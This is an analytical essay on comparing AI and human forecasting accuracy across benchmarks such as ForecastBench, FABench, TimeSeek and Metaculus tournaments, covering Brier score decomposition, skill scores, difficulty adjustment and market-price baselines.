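Because question sets expire, testers often have to compare a new model's score on a new set with an older model's score on an old one. Raw Brier scores are unsuitable for this comparison because they also depend on how difficult the questions are. When Murphy compared several agents on old ForecastBench questions, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

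### What a forecaster without skill scores

A constant forecast of the Yes rate b scores b(1 − b). The table shows how much this varies between sets.

| Question set | Yes rate | Brier score of the constant forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions, Murphy's samples | 11% to 14% | 0.098 to 0.120 | 69 to 65 |
| FABench, 300 Polymarket questions, March 2026 | 22% | 0.173 | 58.4 |
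| Bosse and colleagues | 29% | 0.207 | 54.5 |
| ForecastBench template questions, Murphy's samples | 41% to 44% | 0.242 to 0.246 | 51 to 50 |
| FABench, 287 questions, July 2026 | 62% | 0.236 | 51.5 |
| FABench, 232 written questions, March 2026 | 63% | 0.233 | 51.7 |

The constant forecast scores at least 65 on the ForecastBench market samples. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested on their July set, with full access to search, scored 58.4. Their two March sets have the same forecast date, but the constant forecast's scores on them differ by 6.7 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of the eight agents that used search on the July set.

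Deleting questions until two sets have the same Yes rate would make honest forecasts score badly. To raise the Polymarket set from 22% to 63%, a tester would have to keep every question that resolved Yes and only about 17% of those that resolved No. By the formula for logical leakage, events with a 20% chance of happening would then resolve Yes 60% of the time among the remaining questions, so an honest forecast of 20% would be too low.

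### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

It is better to keep all the questions and separate the effect of the Yes rate from the rest of the score. Bosse and colleagues do this with a standard formula:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

The tester sorts the forecasts into ten bins by probability and compares each bin's average forecast with the share of its questions that resolved Yes. Calibration is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better. Refinement is the average squared gap between each bin's share of Yes outcomes and b, the Yes rate of the whole set. Higher is better, because the forecaster's probabilities then separate questions that tend to resolve Yes from those that tend to resolve No. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is the same for every forecaster on the set.

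Suppose a question set has a Yes rate of 29%, and one bin holds 100 forecasts that average 75%. If 60 of the events in that bin happen, its calibration gap is (0.75 − 0.60)² = 0.023, and its refinement is (0.60 − 0.29)² = 0.096. These forecasts are overconfident, but the events in the bin still happen about twice as often as those in the whole set.

For Gemini 3 Pro on the full set, the formula gives

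0.013 − 0.085 + 0.207 = 0.135

The reported Brier score is 0.134. Rounding and variation among forecasts within a bin account for some of the difference. Nearly half of the calibration term, at least 0.006, comes from assigning too much probability to Yes overall.

Even with the formula, refinement isn't comparable between sets, because it can't exceed uncertainty, which depends on each set's Yes rate. Gemini 3 Pro's refinement of 0.085 is 41% of the maximum on this set. On a set with a Yes rate of 12%, the maximum would be 0.106, so 0.085 would be 80% of the maximum and a much stronger result.

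Merkle and Hartman (2018) argue in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that standard Brier score decompositions suit repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to question sets that mix topics and time horizons. A model could be overconfident about elections and underconfident about earnings, and the two errors could cancel within a probability bin.

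Small sets also make calibration look worse than it is, because the share of Yes outcomes in a bin depends partly on luck. With ten bins, luck adds about 0.001 to the calibration term on a set of 1,500 questions and about 0.006 on a set the size of FABench.

### A generated set that separates strong models from weak ones

Bosse and colleagues' main results date from late 2025. The last column shows how much lower each model's Brier score was than the constant forecast's, as a share of the constant forecast's score.

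| Model | Source of the research notes | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement | Improvement on the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 28% |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 13% |

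The models rank as one would expect if the questions measured ability. Each large model beats the smaller one from the same family, and the newest model ranks first. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the samples. Resampling questions individually treats them as unrelated, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

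The first three models used the same notes, so the differences between them come from judgment rather than research. The two Gemini 2.5 models used notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had collected, and GPT-5 Mini may have done better than them because GPT-5's notes were better.

In another experiment on 500 of the questions, an agent broke each question into three to five smaller ones. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results as extra notes. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it scored better with the notes in 94.4% of resamples. Bosse and colleagues present this as evidence that more effort leads to better forecasts on these questions.

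The three-part formula suggests that the extra work only made Gemini 3 Pro's probabilities more realistic, without making the model any better at telling Yes from No. Calibration improved from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The calibration gain may be partly luck, because Gemini 3 Pro's calibration term on the full set was only 0.013 without the extra notes.

### Skill relative to the Yes rate

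The last column of the table is a skill score:

Skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the constant forecast scores 0. This scale is the simplest way to compare scores from sets with different Yes rates, since it needs only the outcomes.

FABench's March sets are a real case where it reverses the raw order. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on the Polymarket questions and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the written ones.

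| | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | 300 Polymarket questions | 232 written questions |
| Constant forecast | 0.1731 | 0.2333 |
| Brier score without search | 0.1672 | 0.2106 |
| Skill without search | 3% | 10% |
| Brier score with the news archive | 0.1490 | 0.2247 |
| Skill with the news archive | 14% | 4% |

Without search, Qwen3.8-27B has a much better Brier score than DeepSeek (0.1672 against 0.2106). But the adjustment puts DeepSeek ahead, with a skill of 1 − 0.2106/0.2333 = 0.10 against Qwen's 1 − 0.1672/0.1731 = 0.03. This ranking is probably right, because DeepSeek also scored higher on the Brier Index without search (53.8 against 52.4) on the July set, where both models answered the same 287 questions.

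With the archive, the skill score wrongly puts Qwen3.8-27B well ahead of DeepSeek, which led by 57.2 to 54.9 when both used the archive in July. One possible reason is that agents could make up to 50 tool calls per question on the Polymarket set but only 20 on the written set. The archive may also have held less useful news about the written questions. A skill score can't correct for either difference.

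Skill scores also don't account for differences in difficulty between question sets with the same Yes rate. Suppose half the events in one set have a 2% chance of happening and half have a 98% chance, and anyone who reads the news can tell which is which. In another set, every event has a 50% chance. Both sets have a Yes rate of 50% and an uncertainty of 0.25, but an ordinary forecaster scores about 0.02 on the first set, a skill of 92%, while even the best possible forecaster has a skill of zero on the second.

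### Skill relative to the crowd

A crowd forecast shows how hard each question looked at the time. The tester can subtract the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's on every question and average the differences. A negative result means the forecaster beat the crowd.

The subtraction helps only when forecasters answered different questions. When they answered the same questions, everyone's score changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Vaticinus Research confirmed this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), where the rankings with and without the subtraction were identical on 25 ForecastBench rounds.

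Some testers divide the forecaster's score by the crowd's score instead of subtracting one from the other. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, warns that such ratios are biased and unstable in small samples. Suppose the market price is 97% on each of 20 questions and all of them resolve Yes. The crowd scores 0.0009, and a forecaster who said 94% scores 0.0036. Subtracting gives a trivial difference of 0.0027, but dividing makes the forecaster look four times as bad as the crowd.

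Most generated questions have no crowd forecast, which is the main limitation. Wang and colleagues ran 249 keyword searches on Polymarket for contracts matching their 254 written questions and found 21. Only two resolve under exactly the same rule as the matching question. The other 19 use a different source or treat a postponement differently, so their prices are forecasts of slightly different events.

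### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench has to compare models that took part months or years apart. It does so by adjusting each Brier score for the difficulty of the question:

Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the answer was No, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a raw score of 0.49, which looks bad. Subtracting the difficulty gives −0.15, because the forecaster did better than the price on a question with an unexpected answer.

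Template questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of all the models that answered them. Its statistical model treats each score as the sum of an effect for the forecaster, an effect for the question and an error. In a simplified example where lower scores are better, forecaster A scores 0.12 on a spring set and forecaster B scores 0.18 on an autumn set. A third forecaster answered both sets and scored 0.13 in spring and 0.22 in autumn, so the autumn set was harder for it by 0.09. Subtracting that difference from B's score gives an adjusted score of 0.09, which is better than A's 0.12.

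Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.78 for a skill score relative to a reference forecast and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence that the adjustment helps, although real questions may differ from simulated ones in ways that matter.

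#### Where the adjustment falls short

The adjustment relies on a chain of shared questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the human forecasters of July 2024, so only intermediate models link the two. Errors can add up along such a chain.

For market questions, subtracting the price's full Brier score seems to correct too much. Dominus analyzed 423,396 forecasts and found that when the price's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. If the price's Brier score is 0.10 higher on one set than on another, the adjustment would make the average forecaster look about 0.033 better on the harder set. That is twice the gap Bosse and colleagues found between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The error is smaller for strong forecasters, whose advantage over the price depends less on difficulty.

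Published scores also change over time. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty back before converting to the Brier Index, and that average changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the average rose by 37% and the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they had made all their forecasts in 2024. Anyone comparing two ForecastBench scores should therefore take both from the leaderboard on the same day.

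Subtraction also assumes that a hard question is harder for everyone by the same amount. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a method from educational testing to estimate forecasters' expertise together with each event's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply the event separates good forecasters from poor ones). These extra estimates could help with mixed question sets, but they would require many forecasters per question, which few backtests have.

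ForecastBench has calculated difficulties for its own questions, but not for those in a tester's new private set. Murphy therefore compares two agents only on questions both answered. When that is impossible, a tester can instead run the same reference model on every new set and report how far ahead of it each forecaster scores. The reference model's training cutoff must come before every forecast date, and its search tools must stay the same. Several reference models are better than one, because a single model may be weak on one set's topics.

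### The Brier Index changes the scale, not the ranking

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) introduced the Brier Index because people find squared probabilities hard to interpret. An index of 70 is the score a forecaster gets by giving 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't, and it does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

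The index rises whenever the average Brier score falls, so both rank forecasters the same way on a single question set. The index doesn't correct for an easy or skewed set. It also magnifies differences between low Brier scores. An improvement from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while one from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4 points. A two-point lead on a market set full of near-certain questions therefore reflects a smaller Brier difference than a two-point lead on a template set.

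Murphy notes that averaging the index over two sets can change how forecasters rank. In this example, B has the better average Brier score, but A has the better average index.

| | Market questions | Template questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Brier score | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.100 |
| B, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| A, Brier Index | 80.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| B, Brier Index | 70.0 | 68.4 | 69.2 |

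Unlike the Brier score, the index is not strictly proper. On a single question with a 70% chance of Yes, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an index of 58, and one who says 100% can expect 70. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then corrected the error in March 2026 after readers pointed it out. The incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears with ten independent questions, so it hardly matters for a real question set. This holds only if the tester averages the Brier scores before converting the result to the index. Converting each question's score separately would bring the incentive back at any sample size.

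### Why short-answer scores are on a different scale

None of these adjustments makes scores on short-answer questions comparable with scores on yes-or-no questions. An agent that answered a yes-or-no question under FutureSim's rule, splitting its probability between the two options, would earn 1 minus twice its Brier score. A 50% forecast would therefore earn 0.5, which would be an excellent average on questions with many plausible answers.

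The number of plausible answers affects scores on short-answer and yes-or-no questions in opposite ways. Suppose a forecaster knows who the candidates for a post are but considers them all equally likely to win. The tester can ask one short-answer question about who will win, or a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate.

| Candidates | Short-answer score | Yes rate of the separate questions | Brier Index on the separate questions |
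|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 20% | 60 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 5% | 78 |

With 20 candidates, FutureSim's rule lets the forecaster name only five. As the list grows, an equally ignorant forecaster scores worse in one format and better in the other. Rescaling the scores can't remove this difference, because the short-answer format also tests whether the forecaster can think of the right candidate. The only useful way to compare the formats is to have the same forecasters answer both and check whether they rank in the same order.

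### Whether the two kinds of questions rank forecasters alike

If forecasters rank in the same order on market questions and generated questions, a tester could use whichever set is cheaper. ForecastBench provides the most evidence, because it scores market and template questions separately. Epoch AI's chart of the results shows the combined score by default, but readers can also view the two separate scores.

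In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 was the best language model on template questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. But GPT-4.5 had largely copied the market prices in its prompt. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, so its lead is weak evidence that it understood the events.

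The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) counts 17 submissions above the human benchmark on template questions. On market questions, it names one, from the company Cassi AI, and mentions one anonymous entry. These counts come from two leaderboards, and new systems are added to the template-question leaderboard weeks earlier, so some of the 17 may not yet have had market scores.

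A ForecastBench leaderboard from April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, shows both scores for its top five AI entries.

| Entry | Template questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's ensemble | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, given the market price | 61.5 | 75.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5, given the market price | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| Foresight-32B | 61.1 | 74.9 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With five entries this is very weak evidence, since unrelated rankings would correlate at least this strongly about one time in five. The entries are also within 0.7 points of each other on template questions. Choosing the top five by overall score also distorts the correlation, because an entry that is weak on one kind of question must be strong on the other to make the list.

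#### Murphy's comparison on shared questions

Murphy's results are easier to compare because the agents answered the same questions. Murphy developed the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that updates a written summary of the evidence and a probability after each search. The table compares it with three agents from the leaderboard and with a baseline that uses no AI. The baseline repeats the market price on market questions, and on template questions it gives the share of similar past questions that resolved Yes.

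| Forecaster | Market, October 2025 | Template, October 2025 | Market, November 2025 | Template, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | 81.3 | 62.4 | 86.7 | 63.1 |
| Cassi | 80.1 | 61.8 | 84.2 | 57.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | 61.4 | no entry | no entry |
| Foresight-32B | no entry | no entry | 81.0 | 57.6 |
| Baseline without AI | 81.4 | 56.7 | 81.6 | 59.9 |

In October, the three agents finished in the same order on both kinds of questions. In November, Cassi and Foresight-32B swapped places on template questions, but only 0.2 points separated them. In October, the baseline came first on market questions and last on template questions, and including it with the agents lowers the rank correlation from 1 to −0.2. Agreement between the two kinds of questions therefore depends heavily on how forecasters use the market price, which all the agents in the table could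 see.

The same study suggests that different improvements raise scores on the two kinds of questions. Murphy ran the agent with and without its written summary. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the summary added 5.3 points on market questions and 0.7 on template questions. With Gemini 3 Flash, it added 4.1 points on market questions and nothing measurable on template questions. A developer who tested only on template questions might have dropped a feature that helped on market questions.

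#### Questions written by language models

Template questions are a poor substitute for questions that language models write about one-off events. The available comparisons on such model-written questions cover only a few pairs of models. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 on Bosse and colleagues' questions and is also ahead of it in both columns of the April leaderboard. GLM 5.3 beat Qwen3.8-27B, both with the archive and without search, on FABench's Polymarket questions from March and on its July set, in which 89% of the questions were written by language models.

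These pairs all agree, which is mildly encouraging. But GLM 5.3's leads were between 0.6 and 1.3 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's leads on ForecastBench are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Neither case shows what would happen with a model that is unusually good at a particular skill, such as reading prices or spotting stalled legislation.

Chance also limits how closely any two rankings can agree. Vaticinus Research split the market questions in each ForecastBench round into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.87, although both halves came from the same source. If two question sets each have a reliability of 0.87 and measure the same ability, their rankings should correlate at about √(0.87 × 0.87) = 0.87. At those reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.60 would imply a true correlation of about 0.69.

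The limit is lower for closely matched models. Each round in that analysis includes models with and without the market price in their prompts, and Dominus found that including the price typically improves a model's score by about 16 points on the Brier Index. Such large gaps make a ranking look reliable even if the order of the best few models is mostly luck.

FABench almost allows a direct test, because the same eight models answered 254 written questions and 33 Polymarket questions with the same forecast date and search tools. But 33 questions are too few to separate models with similar scores. If the per-question difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the average difference over 33 questions is 0.026, while the five leading agents are less than 0.01 apart on the whole set.

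A convincing test would need several hundred questions of each kind from the same months, and a wide range of forecasters without access to market prices. The number of forecasters matters as much as the number of questions. With only 20 forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92.

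## Comparing AI with human forecasts on each kind of question

To find out whether a model forecasts as well as people do, testers need human forecasts made with the same information, not just a ranking of models. Market questions come with a crowd forecast from just before the forecast date, but most generated questions don't. Testers can't collect an equivalent forecast later, because people would already know about events after that date.

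### What copying the price is worth

ForecastBench originally graded forecasts on open questions against the crowd forecast, so an agent with search could match the benchmark's standard by looking it up, as Paleka and colleagues point out. If a market gave an event 36%, an agent that found that price and answered 36% would have had a perfect score until the question resolved, while an agent with good reasons to say 60% would have had a worse score of 0.06.

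ForecastBench no longer seems to score open questions this way. In August 2026, Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score from their 57 resolved questions alone, so open questions can't have counted toward it.

Copying the market price still gets a forecaster a respectable score. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, prompts include each market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged.

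| Forecaster, August 2026 | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Price from the prompt, copied | 70.9 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have scored better if they had copied the market price instead of adjusting it. Copying the price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. A score of 70 on these questions is therefore not evidence of forecasting skill, even though it looks good.

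Copying the market price is hard to detect from the forecasts alone. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But half the questions had prices close to 0 or 1, where a competent forecaster would often agree with the market anyway.

### Measuring what a forecaster adds to the price

Paleka and colleagues propose showing the market price to every forecaster and measuring how much each one improves on it. People on forecasting platforms can also see the crowd forecast and try to beat it. In a backtest, the tester would put the stored price in every prompt and subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the price's, so a forecaster who copies the price would score zero.

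If the price is r, the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected improvement is

(r − q)² − (p − q)²

This is positive only when p is closer to the truth than r. Suppose the price is 36% and a forecaster says 50%. On average, the forecaster will score better than the price if the true chance is above 43%, the midpoint, and worse if it is below.

Few entries on ForecastBench pass this test. Dominus compared 527 of them with the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price given in the prompts. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date and none was significantly better.

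Cassi AI's entry came close, beating the market price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), as did the superforecasters' median forecast, which beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, because the organizers recruited them as the human benchmark before anyone had results. It is less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it scored highly on largely the same questions.

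*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* instead measures a forecast's contribution by how much better one can predict the outcomes from the price and the forecast together than from the price alone. With this measure, a forecaster can get credit for information that traders missed, even if it is less accurate than the market overall.

Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the models improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 per question, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09. For events the market prices at 50%, a gain of 0.09 is like knowing the true chance is 71% (or 29%), while a gain of 0.001 is like knowing it is 52%.

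The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters in a single round, so its exact size is uncertain. Most of the models worked from simple prompts and did no research. Systems that did research added slightly more, but the difference was not robust. The result is good evidence that a model with no new information adds little to a market price, but weak evidence about today's research agents.

### Hiding the price

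The tester can instead withhold the market price and see whether the AI matches the market's accuracy. FABench does this by blocking prediction-market sites, but news articles also quote market odds.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI system did about as well as the market, which is unsurprising for a forecaster that starts from market odds. According to its own explanation, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, and it listed Polymarket among its sources for another.

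Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat both the market and the AI on the September 2025 decision, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.006 worse than theirs. The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the whole test covered at most about 14 of them.

A tester who hides the market price from the agents should search their notes for betting odds and market trackers, and report scores with and without the questions where these appear. Showing the price is simpler and suits a test of whether an AI can improve on the market. Hiding it makes more sense if the AI will later forecast events that have no market.

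### When in a market's life the question is asked

A market's price usually becomes more accurate as the close approaches, so the forecast date affects whether an AI can beat the price. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets about politics, sport, economics, science and finance. Each model forecast every market at five points between opening and close. In a market of median length (89 days), the first point was about 21 hours after opening and the last about 21 hours before closing. The models could search the web with a date limit but did not receive the market price.

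The table gives 1 minus the ratio of each model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive number means the model beat the market. It includes the four models that did so at the first point, and Gemini 3 Pro for comparison.

| Model, with search | 1% of the market's life | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 |
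| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Kimi-k2 | +0.01 | −0.11 | −0.60 | −0.91 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |

Only Claude was still ahead after a quarter of the market's life, and from the halfway point all ten models were behind. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few traders, so a model can still find public information that the price doesn't reflect. Later prices reflect many more trades.

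The ratio exaggerates the decline because the market's Brier score shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. If the market scored 0.03 just before the close, Claude's −0.83 would mean a Brier score of 0.055, only 0.025 worse than the market's. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and Kimi-k2's early lead is small enough to be luck.

Leaked information in the date-limited search results could have helped the models most when the market opened, because the outcome was least clear then. But leaks can't explain every early lead, since GPT-5.2 and Kimi-k2 beat the opening price by more without search than with it.

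How well models compare with the market depends on the market's confidence as well as its age. When the price was between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten models beat the market. When it was below 10% or above 90%, all ten did much worse. When Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 percentage points, it beat the market in 81% of the 68 uncertain cases but in only 20% of the 81 nearly certain ones. Dominus found a similar pattern in ForecastBench's much larger collection of forecasts, where the average entry compared best with the market on questions priced near 50%.

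A tester could therefore make the same AI look better than the market by choosing forecast dates soon after opening, or worse by choosing dates near the close. When all questions share one forecast date, as in FABench, the markets are at different stages, so the result depends on the proportion at each stage. The tester should record each market's price, how long it had been open and how long it had left, and report the comparison separately for early and late markets.

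### Finding a human baseline for generated questions

For generated questions, the tester can pay people to forecast. The people have to forecast before the outcomes are known, so this works for questions written in advance but not for questions written from last year's news.

In July 2024, ForecastBench's organizers collected forecasts from superforecasters and members of the public on both market and template questions. In *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, the best models of the time did about as well as the median member of the public and significantly worse than the superforecasters. By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd, according to Bastani and colleagues, so a tester who had recruited only the public would have learned little about later models.

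Having skilled forecasters answer many questions is expensive. Good Judgment says that about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, while even its smallest commercial projects use at least 16. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a Brier gap of 0.01 would take 1,764 questions, or about 14,000 human forecasts at eight per question.

Matching questions to existing markets is cheaper and works for past dates, but only 21 of FABench's 254 written questions had a match, and only two of those were exact. Wang and colleagues added the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket and compared the models with the market on all 54.

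With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on the Brier Index, and the best three were slightly ahead of it. Without search, all eight were behind the market by 1.8 to 10.8 points.

#### What 54 questions can show

If the market scored 60 on these questions, a Brier score of 0.16, the best model's 2.7-point lead is a Brier gap of about 0.02. The standard error over 54 questions is also about 0.02, assuming as before that the difference between the model's and the market's scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. Within two standard errors, the best model could be anywhere from about 0.02 worse than the market to 0.06 better.

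Without search, the weakest model trailed the market by about 0.10, or nearly five standard errors. The 54 questions are therefore enough to show that it was far behind, but too few to show that any model beat the market with search. Estimating the gap between a model and the market to within 0.01 would take about 860 questions.

Picking the best three of eight models after seeing the scores also favors the models, since some probably scored well by luck. The question about GPT-6's release favors them too, because its presence in the set gave away the answer, and traders on July 1 didn't have that clue. The market may also have been easier to match because people had traded little money on many of these questions. Wang and colleagues' finding that leading agents roughly match the market is plausible, but it doesn't show that they would match a heavily traded one.

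### The dispute over superforecasters

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues that ForecastBench's market questions are closer to its clients' needs than the template questions, such as what a city's temperature will be next month. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data is scarce. In April 2026, the company reported that superforecasters outscored the best AI 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions.

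The superforecasters have since lost that lead. According to Dominus, an AI entry first passed them on June 29, and by August Cassi AI led by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 because of the changing scale described earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July that AI had "likely" reached parity with superforecasters. AI systems had matched them on template questions in May, which the institute considers less impressive because language models are well suited to looking up data and calculating how often things happen. The July conclusion came earlier than the institute's central projections. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a Brier score gap of 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues projected it for March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the Brier Index.

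The evidence fits parity between AI and human forecasters better than it fits an AI lead. On market questions, Cassi's Brier score is about 0.005 better than the superforecasters'. The intervals Dominus reports imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so either could be more accurate.

#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's strongest objection is that the human forecasts are old. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute acknowledges that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

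The company also says the superforecasters had many questions and little time, and worked largely alone. It cites randomized research in which teams of forecasters did better than individuals. The ForecastBench result may therefore underestimate what a well-organized team could do, though nobody has measured the difference on these questions. Such a team would also cost more than the forecasters in the study.

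Good Judgment also suspects that the leading AI systems get their results by collecting market prices. Just copying prices can't explain Cassi's score, which is 4.3 points above what even the market price on the due date would have earned. Cassi may still have started from the price and improved on it, but the superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right".

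The company's criticism of the questions also applies to its own April figures. If some market questions are about data series, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, the superforecasters' earlier lead on market questions was no better a measure of judgment about new situations than the AI's later lead.

Neither category in ForecastBench fully represents the work that Good Judgment describes. To cover that work, a tester could sort questions by whether past data largely determines a good forecast, regardless of their source. The tester could also ask decision-makers which events they care about and write questions about those. Good Judgment wants a live contest of this kind, with regular updates and answers other than Yes or No. It doubts that language models can write the questions, because the ones they wrote in its trials relied on nonexistent data and had ambiguous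 criteria.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same months. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Its tournament from January to April 2026 had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of ten leading bots, chosen by their results on the other questions.

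The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative number means the professionals did better. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability the professionals did.

| Tournament | Questions | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
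|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus' earlier reports that professionals had won every tournament "by a large margin". The spring result does not support that claim. The professionals were ahead on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. The 99 questions are too few to rule out a small real lead for the professionals.

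Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every bot, although the differences between the best bots and many of the professionals were within the margin of error. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. This benefit from combining forecasts also matters for FABench and TimeSeek, which mostly compare one model at a time with a market price that already combines many people's views. In TimeSeek, the average of Claude's and Kimi-k2.5's forecasts still trailed the market overall, but by 40% less than Claude's forecasts alone.

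The bots scored −2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions and +3.5 on 21 questions with numeric answers. These samples are too small to establish a difference, but most backtests use only yes-or-no questions and so could miss an AI advantage on numeric ones. The tournament ended in April 2026, before the release of the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 that Wang and colleagues tested.
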